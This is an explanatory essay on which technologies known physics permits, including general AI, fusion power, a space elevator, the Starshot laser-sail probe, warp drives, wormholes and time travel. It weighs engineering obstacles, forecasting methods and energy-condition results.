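Many researchers think present methods will stall before they reach general AI. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that systems trained mainly on text lack a proper model of the physical world. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, objects that language models do not keep learning from experience once they are in use.

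These gaps may be real, but filling them would take new ideas about software. In 2017, eight researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and it ran on chips already on sale. A new learning method would likewise change which calculations a computer performs without changing the physics of the chip. If the brain uses a trick that present AI lacks, that trick already works in ordinary matter, which is good reason to think people can find it.

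Deutsch argued in his 2012 *Aeon* essay "Creative Blocks" that the laws of physics imply that general AI must be possible, because a universal computer can simulate any physical process. But he thought nobody would build it without a philosophical breakthrough in understanding how minds create new explanations.

Trends can't be used to predict when such a breakthrough will happen. But the trends in AI already reflect several new ideas, including the transformer and the use of reinforcement learning to teach models to reason step by step. Extrapolating these trends assumes that researchers, and now AI systems, will keep finding new ideas at a similar rate.

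There is now some evidence on whether AI can supply new ideas. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a fast algorithm can approximate the best solution to a hard problem. Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof contains a completely new construction. But METR's staff found nothing useful in the evaluations that AI systems designed a few weeks later. A computer can check a proof line by line, which makes it easy to reward a system for good proofs in training, but a person has to judge whether an evaluation is good.

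## Why do some technologies that break no law fail to arrive?

Known physics allows general AI and, as far as anyone can tell, much longer lives, but this is only weak evidence that we will get either. Known physics also allows fusion power stations, cables that reach into orbit and probes to other stars. Engineers proposed all three more than sixty years ago, and nobody has built any of them.

### Fusion power

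Fusion has worked on Earth since 1952, in hydrogen bombs, but a power station has to release the energy steadily. Most designs fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, at more than 100 million degrees. Engineers either hold the hot gas in a magnetic field, usually in a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak, or crush a pellet of fuel with lasers so fast that it burns before it flies apart.

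Physicists measure success in fusion by Q, the energy released divided by the energy that heats the fuel. Only the National Ignition Facility in California, which uses lasers, has passed Q = 1 (Shankland 2026, *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*). In its best published shot, in April 2025, 2.08 megajoules of laser light released 8.6 megajoules from a fuel pellet, a Q of about 4. But the lasers draw about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the fusion energy was only about 3 per cent of the electricity used. To release a gigawatt of heat, the facility would have to burn about 116 such pellets a second, and it burns one or two a day.

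A station producing a gigawatt of fusion power would also need about 56 kilograms of tritium fuel a year, more than the world's entire civilian stock. It would have to make its own by letting neutrons from the reaction strike lithium, and nobody has done that on the scale required.

Tokamaks are closer to steady operation, but slow to build. In 2006, the partners in ITER, the international tokamak in France, planned to switch it on in 2016. By July 2026 they had installed six of the nine sections of its vessel and expected to install the last in about a year, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). Research is due to start in 2034. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the American company that employs Shankland, is building a smaller tokamak called SPARC with stronger magnets. In August 2026 it expected to start the machine within months. The design aims for a Q above 10.

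Lack of money explains part of the delay in fusion power. In 1976 US government planners estimated that a demonstration fusion power station could run by about 1990 with maximum effort, and that spending held at the 1978 level would never produce one. Spending later fell below that level. Investors have since become more interested. *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* (Proctor, 2026) reports on the company's latest funding, and *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (TechSpot, 2026) notes that another company, Helion, plans to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028.

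Even a working fusion station might cost too much. Tang, Noll and colleagues, in *Nuclear energy*, argue that the magnetic and laser designs are unlikely to become competitive, because their costs will fall too slowly as firms build more of them. Live in the Future's *Fusion Power Needs 34 Capacity Doublings to Halve Its Cost* reports their estimate that costs will fall by 2 to 8 per cent with each doubling of capacity. Earlier studies had assumed 8 to 20 per cent, and the figure for solar modules has been 26 per cent.

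If the first fusion power station produces one gigawatt, fusion capacity would have to double about 13 times to match all the generating capacity in the world today. By then the cost would have fallen by only 23 per cent at a learning rate of 2 per cent, but by two-thirds at a rate of 8 per cent. The estimate therefore allows for very different costs, and it rests on comparisons with other technologies because nobody has built a fusion power station.

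### A cable to orbit

In 1960 Yuri Artsutanov, an engineer in Leningrad, proposed hanging a cable from a satellite down to the equator. A satellite 35,800 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it stays above the same spot. A counterweight further out would keep the cable taut, and electric cars could climb it into space without rockets.

The cable has to carry its own weight, so it must be thickest at the satellite's height. If every part is under the same stress, the thickness (measured as cross-sectional area) grows by a factor of

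A(top) / A(ground) = e^(48.4/s)

Here s is the material's strength divided by its density, in megajoules per kilogram. The 48.4 is the energy, in megajoules, needed to lift a kilogram from the equator to that height, after allowing for the help from the Earth's rotation.

| Material | s (MJ/kg) | Growth in area from ground to top |
|---|---|---|
| Steel wire | 0.35 | About 10⁶⁰ |
| Best commercial carbon fibre | 3.9 | About 250,000 |
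| Short bundles of carbon nanotubes | 50 | 2.6 |

Steel is far too weak, but carbon nanotubes, which are rolled-up sheets of carbon one atom thick, are easily strong enough. A team at Tsinghua University in Beijing measured their strength in 2018 on bundles only centimetres long. The longest single nanotube on record is about half a metre.

A longer fibre is more likely to contain a weak spot, and the engineer Nicola Pugno estimated in 2006 that flaws would cut a full cable's strength by about 70 per cent. That would lower s to 15 and raise the growth in area to about 25, or about 640 with a safety factor of two. Such a cable would be very heavy, but not absurdly so. The obstacle is that nobody knows how to make tens of thousands of kilometres of the material, even at the lower strength.

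### A gram at a fifth of the speed of light

Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.25 light years away. To reach it within a working lifetime, a craft has to travel at a sizeable fraction of the speed of light, c. Its kinetic energy is then

E = (γ − 1)mc², with γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

At a fifth of the speed of light, a one-gram craft has about 1.9 × 10¹² joules of kinetic energy, which a one-gigawatt power station produces in about half an hour. A thousand-tonne ship, a little over twice the mass of the International Space Station, would have a billion times as much. That is 1.9 × 10²¹ joules, or about three years of the world's present energy use, not counting losses in accelerating it.

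Chemical rockets cannot come near such speeds, because a rocket's speed depends on the speed of its exhaust. Fusion would produce a far faster exhaust. *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (Bailer-Jones, 2026) describes Daedalus, a fusion rocket that the British Interplanetary Society designed in the 1970s. It would have weighed more than 50,000 tonnes, nearly all of it fuel, and carried a 450-tonne payload past Barnard's Star at 12 per cent of the speed of light. Its engine needed to burn 250 pellets a second for four years, each releasing about 20,000 times as much energy as the best fusion shot in California. Stopping at the star would square the ratio of starting mass to final mass.

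The alternative is to leave the engine behind and push the craft with a laser. Light carries momentum, so a laser of power P exerts a force of 2P/c on a perfect mirror. A hundred gigawatts gives about 670 newtons, roughly the weight of an adult, which is enough to give a craft of a few grams an enormous acceleration.

In 2016 the investor Yuri Milner announced Breakthrough Starshot, a programme to develop a spacecraft pushed by lasers, and pledged $100 million for a proof of concept. A rocket would carry a stack of sails, each about four metres across and less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick, to a height of about 60,000 kilometres. Lasers on the ground, combined into a single beam, would push one sail for about nine minutes. The craft would pass Alpha Centauri, the system that includes Proxima, about twenty years later.

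The push has to be short because a laser beam spreads. Bailer-Jones considers a one-megawatt laser, about the most powerful that can run for long periods, pushing a ten-gram sail. By the time the sail reached 1 per cent of the speed of light, it would be 45 times as far away as the Sun, and a beam from a ten-metre telescope would be hundreds of kilometres wide there, so nearly all the light would miss the sail.

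In *The Breakthrough Starshot System Model*, Parkin (2018) searched for the cheapest design. His craft weighs 3.6 grams, including a one-gram payload. Each launch uses 63 gigawatt-hours to power a laser array 2.7 kilometres across, and the craft keeps about 3 per cent of that energy. At the same efficiency, launching the thousand-tonne ship would take about as much energy as the world uses in a century.

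The energy for each small craft would cost only about $6 million, while the array would cost $8 billion, assuming lasers at one cent per watt. That is a ten-thousandth of the price at the time, $100 a watt, at which the design's 200 gigawatts of lasers would cost $20 trillion. If lasers cost ten times as much as assumed, a larger array with less power would keep the total to 2.4 times the original.

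### What Starshot still lacks

| Step | What the design needs | What engineers have done |
|---|---|---|
| Combine the lasers | About 100 million working in step | Tens, in a laboratory |
| Make the sail | Four or five metres across | Pieces a few millimetres across |
| Survive the beam | About 10 gigawatts per square metre, for minutes | 0.3 gigawatts per square metre, for seconds |
| Send data home | A signal across 4.25 light years from a craft of a few grams | A laser link across three times the Earth–Sun distance, from a full-sized spacecraft |

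The third row comes from a test at Delft University of Technology. Norder, Keşkekler and Norte (2026), in *High-Power Laser Drives Motion in Ultra-thin Photonic Crystal Lightsails*, shone a powerful laser at a mirror made of silicon nitride, the leading candidate material for the sail. The mirror was two millimetres wide and 200 nanometres thick. The light pushed it 1.75 thousandths of a millimetre within 50 millionths of a second, but within milliseconds heat had bent it further the other way. A difference of only about 8 °C between the centre and the edge was enough to buckle it. The problem should be worse in space, where there is no air to cool the mirror.

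By the end of the push, light takes over two minutes to travel to the sail and back, so the sail must also stay centred on the beam without steering from the ground. The lasers have to correct for turbulence in the air millions of times a second. A beam that strong could be used as a weapon, so other governments would have to tolerate it.

Milner's programme is "on hold", its director says in Scientific American's *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*. The physicist Philip Lubin, whose plan inspired it, calculates that it spent about $4.5 million. In *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)* (2026), James Benford, who led its sail team, estimates that it spent $25 million and says it paused in 2024 after finding credible solutions to the main problems. Neither has published financial accounts, but by either estimate the programme never spent most of the $100 million. Lubin expects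 a real probe to need 30 to 50 years of hard work by a large team.

Others are continuing on a small scale. *Cornell Lightsail Experiment Paves the Way for Interstellar Missions* (Williams, 2026) reports that Cornell University engineers released small sails from the International Space Station in December 2025. They tested how the sails unfold and sent data to the ground, but no laser pushed them.

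### Readiness levels

Benford puts Starshot's results at level 2 on the technology readiness scale, which NASA developed from the 1970s onwards and which now runs from 1 to 9. A technology is at level 1 when somebody has observed the basic principle, and at level 2 when somebody has worked out a use for it. Level 3 requires an experiment showing that the critical part works, level 6 requires a prototype tested in realistic conditions, and level 9 requires success in actual use.

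The scale records what engineers have shown so far. It doesn't measure how hard the next step is, so of two projects at level 2, one may be five years from completion and the other a century. It also ignores cost and demand. American engineers ran nuclear-heated rocket engines on the ground in the 1960s, which put them high on the scale, but nobody has flown one. Concorde reached level 9, and its airlines retired it in 2003.

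Readiness can also fall. The United States stopped making a secret warhead material, code-named Fogbank, around 1989. When it needed more in the 2000s, engineers had to spend years relearning how to make it. Benford expects the same trouble if Starshot resumes, because its researchers have moved to other work.

### Counting steps and counting routes

A technology that needs several steps arrives only if all of them succeed. To estimate the chance of that, a forecaster multiplies together the chances of the steps, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded. Suppose, for illustration, that Starshot has a 50 per cent chance of getting cheap lasers by 2075, then a 60 per cent chance of combining them, 50 per cent for the sail, 50 per cent for the data link and 40 per cent for the money. The chance that all five steps succeed is 3 per cent, although no single step looks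 unlikely.

The word "given" matters because the chance that somebody pays for a probe might be 10 per cent today, but would be much higher if everything else already worked. Using the 10 per cent would make the answer four times too low.

Nate Silver, an American forecaster, ran into this problem in August 2015. He listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to become the Republican presidential candidate, gave him about an even chance at each, and put his overall chance at 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination, which alone doesn't refute the forecast. But a candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances at the later stages should have been better than even.

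Long lists of steps also tend to describe only one design. If four independent teams each have a 16 per cent chance of making a good sail, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.84⁴, or about 50 per cent, so a difficult technology can still be a reasonable bet. Extra attempts help less when they share a weakness. Every sail needs the laser array, for example, and even a fusion rocket, which doesn't, still needs funding.

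### Bostrom's completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in his essay *The Future of Humanity* (2009) that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops. He calls this the technological completion conjecture.

The conjecture is more cautious than Clarke's prediction that people will achieve whatever they want badly enough. It concerns capabilities, such as cheap travel to orbit, rather than particular machines. A space elevator is only one way to provide that capability. Reusable rockets have lowered launch prices since the 2010s, and each further cut weakens the case for an elevator. People could therefore fulfil the conjecture without building one.

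Work on one route to a capability can also stop while science as a whole continues. In Project Orion, American engineers planned to propel a spaceship with a series of small nuclear bombs, and they tested the idea with ordinary explosives. Bailer-Jones attributes the project's cancellation to the treaty that banned nuclear tests in space. The conjecture is consistent with this only if another route provides the same capability.

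Its main weakness is that it sets no date, so no delay could refute it, and it offers little help in deciding whether to expect fusion power in 2040 or 2140.

### Would faster research shorten the wait?

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that AI that speeds up research could bring a century of technological progress within a few years. Millions of AI researchers could pursue every route at once and use simulation to discard bad designs before anyone builds them. In an early example from fusion, Google DeepMind began working with Commonwealth Fusion Systems in October 2025 on software that simulates SPARC's plasma and searches for better ways to run the machine.

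How much this helps depends on how much of the wait is research. If a fraction f of the remaining time is work that AI can do k times as fast, the wait shrinks to

(1 − f) + f/k

of its former length. Suppose a fusion station is 20 years away, with 8 of those years going on design and analysis and 12 on building and testing. AI that did the first part ten times as fast would cut the wait to 12.8 years. Infinitely fast AI would cut it only to 12.

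The formula assumes that the other 12 years stay fixed, which is too pessimistic. A better design may need fewer prototypes, and good simulations can replace some tests. But a simulation's accuracy is limited by the measurements behind it. Norder and colleagues used computer models to illustrate how their mirror buckled, but the models did not reproduce the size of the effect, so they still needed the real mirror and laser to measure it.

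The same split appears in medicine. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a target for a lung disease and design a drug against it, and says it had a candidate within 18 months. Human tests began in late 2021. In June 2025 the company published a trial of 71 patients, in which lung capacity rose on the highest dose and fell on the placebo. The result was good, but the drug still needed larger trials, which take years because doctors have to wait to see how patients do.

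There is little evidence that AI speeds up the discovery of materials, the field that matters most for the space elevator. A widely read 2024 preprint reported that an AI tool had helped scientists at a large company discover 44 per cent more materials, but in May 2025 MIT, where the preprint's author had been a student, announced that it had no confidence in the data. Even a reliable tool of that kind would be of limited help with the elevator, because it would suggest which materials to make, and the elevator needs a way to make one that chemists already know.

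Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that institutions also limit the pace, because organisations need time to change how they work and regulators demand evidence of safety. This limit is partly a matter of choice. In 2023 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided to regulate fusion machines much as it regulates particle accelerators, rather than under the heavier rules for fission reactors.

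Capital may be the easiest constraint to relax. *The Industrial Explosion* (Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes a loop in which AI-run factories make robots that build more factories. If that happened, an $8 billion laser array would become a small purchase. But the loop has to start with existing factories, mines and power stations, so its early rounds would go at the speed of ordinary construction.

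Research cannot shorten some waits below a minimum. A probe travelling at a fifth of the speed of light would take 21 years to reach Proxima Centauri, and its first signal from there would take another four years to reach Earth.

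## Does faster-than-light travel need new physics?

A probe moving at almost the speed of light would still take about 4.25 years to reach Proxima Centauri, by clocks on Earth. To get there sooner, it would have to beat a flash of light that left at the same moment. Under known physics, no engine could make it do that, but it is less clear whether reshaping the space between here and the star could.

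### Why no engine reaches the speed of light

An interstellar probe of mass m travelling at speed v has kinetic energy (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At 90 per cent of the speed of light, this energy is 1.3 times mc². At 99 per cent it is 6.1 times, and at 99.99 per cent it is about 70 times. As v approaches c, γ grows without limit, so reaching the speed of light would take infinite energy.

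Accelerators confirm this. The LHC raises a proton's energy fifteenfold, from 450 billion to 6.8 trillion electronvolts, but the proton gains only about 650 metres per second and remains 3 metres per second slower than light. In Newton's mechanics, its speed would nearly quadruple.

Even below the speed of light, a traveller could reach distant stars within a lifetime, because a moving clock runs slow. Hiscock, in *From Wormholes to the Warp Drive*, describes a ship whose steady acceleration makes its passengers feel their normal weight. It could go to the centre of the Galaxy and back, a round trip of some 60,000 light years, in a little more than 40 years of the crew's time. But 60,000 years would pass on Earth, and the fuel would weigh far more than a planet.

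### A reply that arrives before the question

The energy argument applies only to things that start out slower than light. Someone might discover a signal that always travels faster than light, but it would raise a different problem, because people in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time.

Suppose a ship leaves Earth in year 0 at 0.8 of the speed of light. At that speed, people on Earth and the crew each find that the other's clock runs at 0.6 of the normal rate. In year 10, Earth sends a signal that arrives instantly by Earth's clocks. The ship is then 8 light years away, and its clock reads 10 × 0.6, or 6 years.

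The crew reply at once with an identical transmitter, so their reply arrives instantly by the ship's time. From the ship's point of view, Earth has been moving away at 0.8 of the speed of light, so Earth's clock has been running slow. When the ship's clock reads 6 years, the crew calculate that Earth's clock reads 6 × 0.6, or 3.6 years. The reply therefore reaches Earth in year 3.6, more than six years before Earth sent the question.

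The signals don't have to be instantaneous. If both travel at u times the speed of light, the reply arrives before the first signal was sent whenever the ship is moving faster than 2u/(1 + u²) times the speed of light. For signals ten times as fast as light, a ship moving at a fifth of the speed of light is fast enough.

The example assumes the principle of relativity, that the laws of physics are the same for everyone in steady motion, so the crew's transmitter works on the ship exactly as Earth's works on Earth. If all faster-than-light signals instead had a fixed speed relative to one special state of motion, no reply could arrive before the original message was sent. But that would be new physics, because experimenters have looked for such a state and found none. A faster-than-light signal would therefore either overturn relativity or let people send messages to their own past.

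### Geometry first, matter afterwards

In general relativity the speed limit is local, so nothing can overtake a light ray passing right beside it. Distances can change faster than light could cross them, because space itself can stretch. This is how very distant galaxies recede from us faster than light, although none overtakes the light around it. *Warp Drives and Closed Timelike Curves* (Shoshany and Snodgrass, 2023) calls this a loophole, since the limit applies to objects and not to space.

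To see what the loophole permits, physicists use Einstein's equation:

G_ab = (8πG/c⁴) T_ab

The left side of Einstein's field equation describes how spacetime curves, and the right side describes the energy, momentum and pressure of the matter there. Physicists normally start with some matter, such as a star, and work out the curvature. Hiscock points out that one can also start with any geometry and work out the matter it needs. Every geometry is in that sense a solution, so physicists still have to ask whether such matter can exist and whether the arrangement is stable. A pencil balanced on its point, for example, satisfies the laws of mechanics but is unstable.

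Science-fiction writers once used black holes as tunnels, because physicists found in the 1960s that a ship falling into a spinning or electrically charged black hole might emerge somewhere else. By the end of the 1970s, other physicists had included more physics in the calculation and found that the tunnel is unstable and closes.

Physicists use the energy conditions to judge whether the matter a warp drive would need is plausible. *Observer-robust energy condition verification for warp drive spacetimes* (Le, 2026) states these conditions in their standard form.

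| Condition | What it requires of matter | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Null | Energy density plus pressure in any direction is never negative | Some quantum effects |
| Weak | Every observer, however fast, measures an energy density of zero or more | Some quantum effects |
| Dominant | The weak condition holds, and energy never flows faster than light | Some quantum effects |
| Strong | The matter's gravity pulls things together and never pushes them apart | Some quantum effects; dark energy |

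The null energy condition is the least demanding of the four, and matter that breaks it also breaks the other three. Physicists call matter exotic if it breaks the energy conditions, for example by having a negative energy density. Antimatter is not exotic, because its energy is positive. The accelerating expansion of the universe breaks the strong energy condition, which shows that the conditions are assumptions, not laws of nature.

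### Wormholes

A wormhole is a tunnel through spacetime with two mouths and a narrow throat. Albert Einstein and Nathan Rosen described one in 1935, but in the 1960s John Wheeler and Robert Fuller showed that the simplest kind pinches off before even light can get through. Interest revived when the astronomer Carl Sagan, writing his novel *Contact*, asked the physicist Kip Thorne how its heroine might cross the Galaxy. In 1988 Thorne and his student Michael Morris published a geometry that a person could survive crossing. A traveller could enter one mouth near Earth and soon leave the other near a distant star, arriving before light that had travelled outside the wormhole, but would never overtake light inside it.

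Light rays entering a wormhole's mouth converge, and they have to spread out again on the far side. The gravity of ordinary matter only bends rays together, so the throat must contain matter that breaks the null energy condition, called exotic matter, to push them apart. *Exotic solutions in General Relativity* (Lobo, 2008) reviews attempts to do without it. The physicist Matt Visser designed wormholes with the exotic matter confined to edges and corners, so that a traveller need not touch it, and others reduced the amount. None of them eliminated it from a static wormhole. Nobody knows how to make a wormhole, either.

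In 2018 Juan Maldacena, Alexey Milekhin and Fedor Popov calculated that the negative energy of quantum fields could hold a wormhole open, using types of field much like those in the Standard Model. But going through this wormhole would take longer than travelling between its ends through the space outside, so it would not allow faster-than-light travel.

### Alcubierre's bubble

Alcubierre (1994), in *The warp drive*, wrote down a geometry in which a bubble of flat space carries a ship along:

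ds² = −c²dt² + (dx − v f dt)² + dy² + dz²

Here ds measures the separation between two nearby events, v is the speed of the bubble, and f is a number that equals 1 at the centre of the bubble and falls to 0 outside, where the formula describes ordinary empty space. For a ship at the centre, dx equals v dt, so the bracket is zero and only −c²dt² remains. The ship's clock therefore runs at the same rate as clocks on Earth at any v, and the crew feel no acceleration. In Alcubierre's version, space contracts in front of the bubble and expands behind it, but José Natário later found a version in which it does neither.

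If the bubble speeds up for the first half of a journey of length D and slows down for the second half, with acceleration a, the trip takes about 2√(D/a). Reaching Proxima Centauri in one year would take an acceleration more than 16 times Earth's gravity and a top speed of 8.5 times the speed of light.

Alcubierre then worked out the matter his bubble needs. Observers who drift freely through the bubble's wall find a negative energy density, which grows with the square of the bubble's speed. For a bubble of radius R with a wall of thickness Δ, the total is proportional to

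−v²R²/Δ

so thin walls are expensive. Slowing down does not remove the problem. Lobo and Visser (2004), in *Fundamental limitations on "warp drive" spacetimes*, found that the bubble breaks the energy conditions at any speed, and that even a slow one needs negative energy amounting to a significant fraction of the ship's own mass.

### How much negative energy nature allows

Alcubierre noted that quantum theory permits some negative energy, as in the Casimir effect. In 1948 the physicist Hendrik Casimir predicted that two uncharged metal plates in a vacuum would attract each other, and Steve Lamoreaux measured the force accurately in 1997. In quantum theory the electromagnetic field has some energy even in empty space. Only waves that fit the gap can exist between the plates, so the gap contains less energy than the same volume of empty space. Physicists count the energy of empty space as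 zero, so the energy in the gap is negative, with a density of −π²ħc/(720d⁴) for a gap of width d.

When the plates are 100 nanometres apart, the energy density between them is about −4 joules per cubic metre. For plates one metre square, the energy shortfall is equivalent to the mass of about 3,000 hydrogen atoms, far less than the mass of the plates. Experimenters have measured only the force between the plates and infer the negative energy from theory.

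*Quantum-gravity-inspired Alcubierre warp-drive geometries* (2026) reports that a recent version of Alcubierre's bubble, on a scale of 100 metres and moving at the speed of light, needs up to 3.7 × 10³⁷ joules of negative energy per cubic metre. Casimir plates would reach that density only if they were about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres apart, less than a tenth of the radius of a proton. Nobody can bring metal plates that close, because they are made of atoms.

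Quantum theory also limits how long negative energy can last. In 1995 Larry Ford and Thomas Roman derived a "quantum inequality". If an observer averages the energy density over a time of about τ₀, the result cannot be lower than

−3ħ/(32π²c³τ₀⁴)

Doubling the time over which the energy density is averaged makes the limit 16 times stricter. Over a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second, the average can be no lower than about −0.04 joules per cubic metre.

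Pfenning and Ford (1997), in *The unphysical nature of "Warp Drive"*, applied the inequality to Alcubierre's bubble over times so short that the curved wall would look flat. They found that the wall of a bubble moving at the speed of light could be no thicker than about 100 Planck lengths, or 10⁻³³ metres. Thinner walls need more negative energy, and at this thickness a bubble with a radius of 100 metres would need the equivalent of 6 × 10⁶² kilograms, roughly ten billion times the mass of the visible universe. A wall one metre thick would reduce this to about a quarter of the Sun's mass, but it would violate the inequality.

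These figures are not final. In 1999 Chris Van Den Broeck kept the outside of the bubble microscopic and put a large pocket of space inside it, reached through a narrow neck. According to *On the (im)possibility of warp bubbles*, this cuts the energy to that of a star while still obeying the inequality. Ford and Roman also proved their result only for simple fields in flat space with no boundaries, so it does not stop the Casimir energy from lasting as long as the plates do. Lobo and Crawford (2002), in *Weak energy condition violation and superluminal travel*, warn that the inequality does not settle the question of exotic matter. It makes a useful bubble look hopeless but does not prove that one is impossible.

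### Claims to do without negative energy

In 2020 the physicist Erik Lentz announced a faster-than-light bubble that needed only positive energy, which a plasma (an electrically charged gas) might supply. In *Introducing Physical Warp Drives* (2021), Bobrick and Martire describe positive-energy drives that stay below the speed of light. They argue that every warp drive is a moving shell of material, which needs something to propel it like any other object.

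Santiago, Schuster and Visser (2021) replied in *Generic warp drives violate the null energy condition* that such claims considered only observers who drift freely with the geometry. The weak energy condition requires a non-negative energy density for every observer, including those moving at high speed in other directions.

They also proved that the bubble must break the null condition, using the rate at which a cloud of freely drifting observers spreads out. If matter obeys the condition, that rate can never increase. The rate is zero while the observers are in flat, empty space ahead of the bubble, and it is zero again once the bubble has passed and the observers are back in flat space. If it fell while the bubble was passing, it must have risen again, which the condition forbids. Otherwise it stayed at zero throughout, and they showed separately that a bubble of that kind also breaks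 the condition.

The theorem covers smooth, localised bubbles in which space is flat at each moment and freely drifting clocks all keep the same time. Almost every published design, including Lentz's, meets these requirements. Santiago and colleagues list ways to avoid the theorem, such as a different theory of gravity, large-scale quantum effects or a different kind of warp drive, but find none of them palatable.

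That left a contradiction, since Lentz's bubble met the requirements yet supposedly had positive energy. In *Violations of the Weak Energy Condition for Lentz Warp Drives*, Celmaster and Rubin (2025) rebuilt his geometry, calculated the energy density directly, and found regions where it is negative, even for the freely drifting observers Lentz had used. They traced the discrepancy partly to a sign error, which arose because the central function in his design does not solve his own equation. The negative energy remained after they repaired the function as far as they could.

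Fuchs, Helmerich and colleagues (2024) avoided the theorem in *Constant Velocity Physical Warp Drive Solution* by using a design in which space is curved. Their drive is a shell of matter with an inner radius of 10 metres and an outer radius of 20 metres, moving at a constant speed below that of light. In their computer calculations, it satisfies all four energy conditions. As a test, they compared the times light takes to cross the shell in each direction and found a difference of 7.6 billionths of a second, whereas the times are equal for an ordinary shell.

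The shell has a mass of 2.4 Jupiters. Packed into that space, it would be several hundred thousand times as dense as an atomic nucleus, far denser than any known material. Fuchs and colleagues also have no way to make it accelerate. Simply increasing its speed in the equations brings back negative energy, this time spread through all of space.

Barzegar, Buchert and Vigneron (2026), in *General formalism, classification, and demystification of the current warp-drive spacetimes*, object that the shell does not solve Einstein's equation. Le describes the dispute as being about whether the matter Fuchs and colleagues assume is the matter their geometry requires, but does not settle it. Even if the objection is wrong, the shell is not evidence for faster-than-light travel.

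Le tested four other designs, including Alcubierre's and Van Den Broeck's, for every possible observer at each point. All four break the null condition. In one of them, checking only freely drifting observers would have missed about 73 per cent of the places in the wall where the weak condition fails, so a positive-energy claim based on such a check can be wrong.

*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, still describes the field as divided over the positive-energy solutions. In *The Warp Drive*, dos Santos Pereira (2025) argues that some fluids could support Alcubierre's geometry with positive density. This is hard to reconcile with Alcubierre's formula, in which the freely drifting observers never find a positive energy density. Le mentions a faster-than-light design by Huey that falls outside the theorem because it is neither smooth nor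 localised, but it uses thin membranes of unlimited extent, which nobody could build.

### Starting and steering a bubble

Even with unlimited exotic matter, a crew inside a faster-than-light bubble could not control it. A light pulse sent forwards would reach a point in the front wall where it moved at exactly the bubble's speed, and it would get no further. Nothing the crew did could affect the front of the bubble, so they could not create the bubble, steer it or switch it off. Someone travelling slower than light would have to place equipment along the route beforehand.

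The Russian physicist Serguei Krasnikov proposed a partial remedy. A ship would travel out at just under the speed of light and alter the space behind it as it went, leaving a tube through which it could return faster than light. The outward trip would still be slower than light, but by clocks on Earth the ship could be back soon after it left. The tube would also need negative energy.

Barzegar and colleagues prove a related result for standard bubbles. If the state of the whole universe at one moment fixes everything before and after, no such bubble can start from rest and pass the speed of light. They also cite a theorem by Robert Low that covers any design. If matter obeys the dominant condition and its equations are well behaved, no decision made in one place can affect another place sooner than light could get there. Low's theorem rules out building a shortcut from such matter but not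 finding one that already exists, so it is a weaker objection to wormholes.

Quantum effects probably make a faster-than-light bubble unstable as well. Stefano Finazzi and colleagues calculated that once the bubble exceeded the speed of light, radiation would build up at one wall, and the radiation's energy would grow exponentially until it probably destroyed the bubble. According to the review of alien technology, particles swept up on the way might also emerge with enough energy to irradiate anyone living at the destination, although physicists dispute this too.

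### The verdict

Under known physics, a ship can't accelerate past the speed of light, and a signal can't outrun light through ordinary space. Doing either would need new physics, since particle accelerators have tested relativity very close to the speed of light.

It is not yet known whether warp drives and wormholes are possible, though the evidence leans heavily against them. Quantum fields can break the energy conditions, and nobody has tested how they behave in the strongly curved spacetime these designs need, which the Core Theory doesn't cover.

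A mathematical proof could change the verdict to "needs new physics". For ordinary quantum fields in flat spacetime, physicists have proved that negative energy cannot outweigh positive energy along the whole path of a light ray. Extending this proof to curved spacetime, with the effects of gravity included, would rule out wormholes as shortcuts. It might not rule out every warp bubble. The physicist Ken Olum proved that faster-than-light travel requires negative energy, but Shoshany and Snodgrass argue that one of his assumptions fails for Alcubierre's design.

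Observations of dark energy could push the verdict the other way. If its density never changes, dark energy just meets the null condition, but Lobo reported hints in 2008 that it might violate it. In 2025 the DESI galaxy survey found signs that the density has changed, and in some analyses dark energy violated the null condition in the past. If astronomers confirmed such a violation, they would have found exotic matter filling the universe. Each cubic metre contains less than a billionth of a joule of dark energy, too little to run a warp drive, but physicists could no longer assume that nature allows exotic matter only in tiny quantum amounts.

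## Does time travel need new physics?

Most schemes for travelling faster than light would also allow travel into the past, as in the example where a reply reached Earth before the question was sent. Travel into the future needs only speed, and astronauts already do it to a small degree.

### Travelling to the future

Physicists call the slowing of a moving clock time dilation. If clocks that stay behind record a time t, a clock that leaves at speed v and comes back records only

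τ = t √(1 − v²/c²)

An astronaut who spends six months on the International Space Station, moving at about 7.7 kilometres per second, comes home about 0.0045 seconds younger than if she had stayed on the ground. This figure accounts for the station's altitude, where weaker gravity makes clocks run slightly faster.

Physicists at CERN put the formula to a much harder test in the 1970s, using muons in a storage ring 14 metres across. A muon at rest lasts 2.2 millionths of a second on average. At 99.94 per cent of the speed of light, this should increase about 29 times by the formula, to 64.4 millionths of a second, and the measured lifetime agreed to about one part in a thousand. The muons were turning so sharply that they underwent an acceleration of about 10¹⁸ times the Earth's gravity, which made no detectable difference to their lifetimes.

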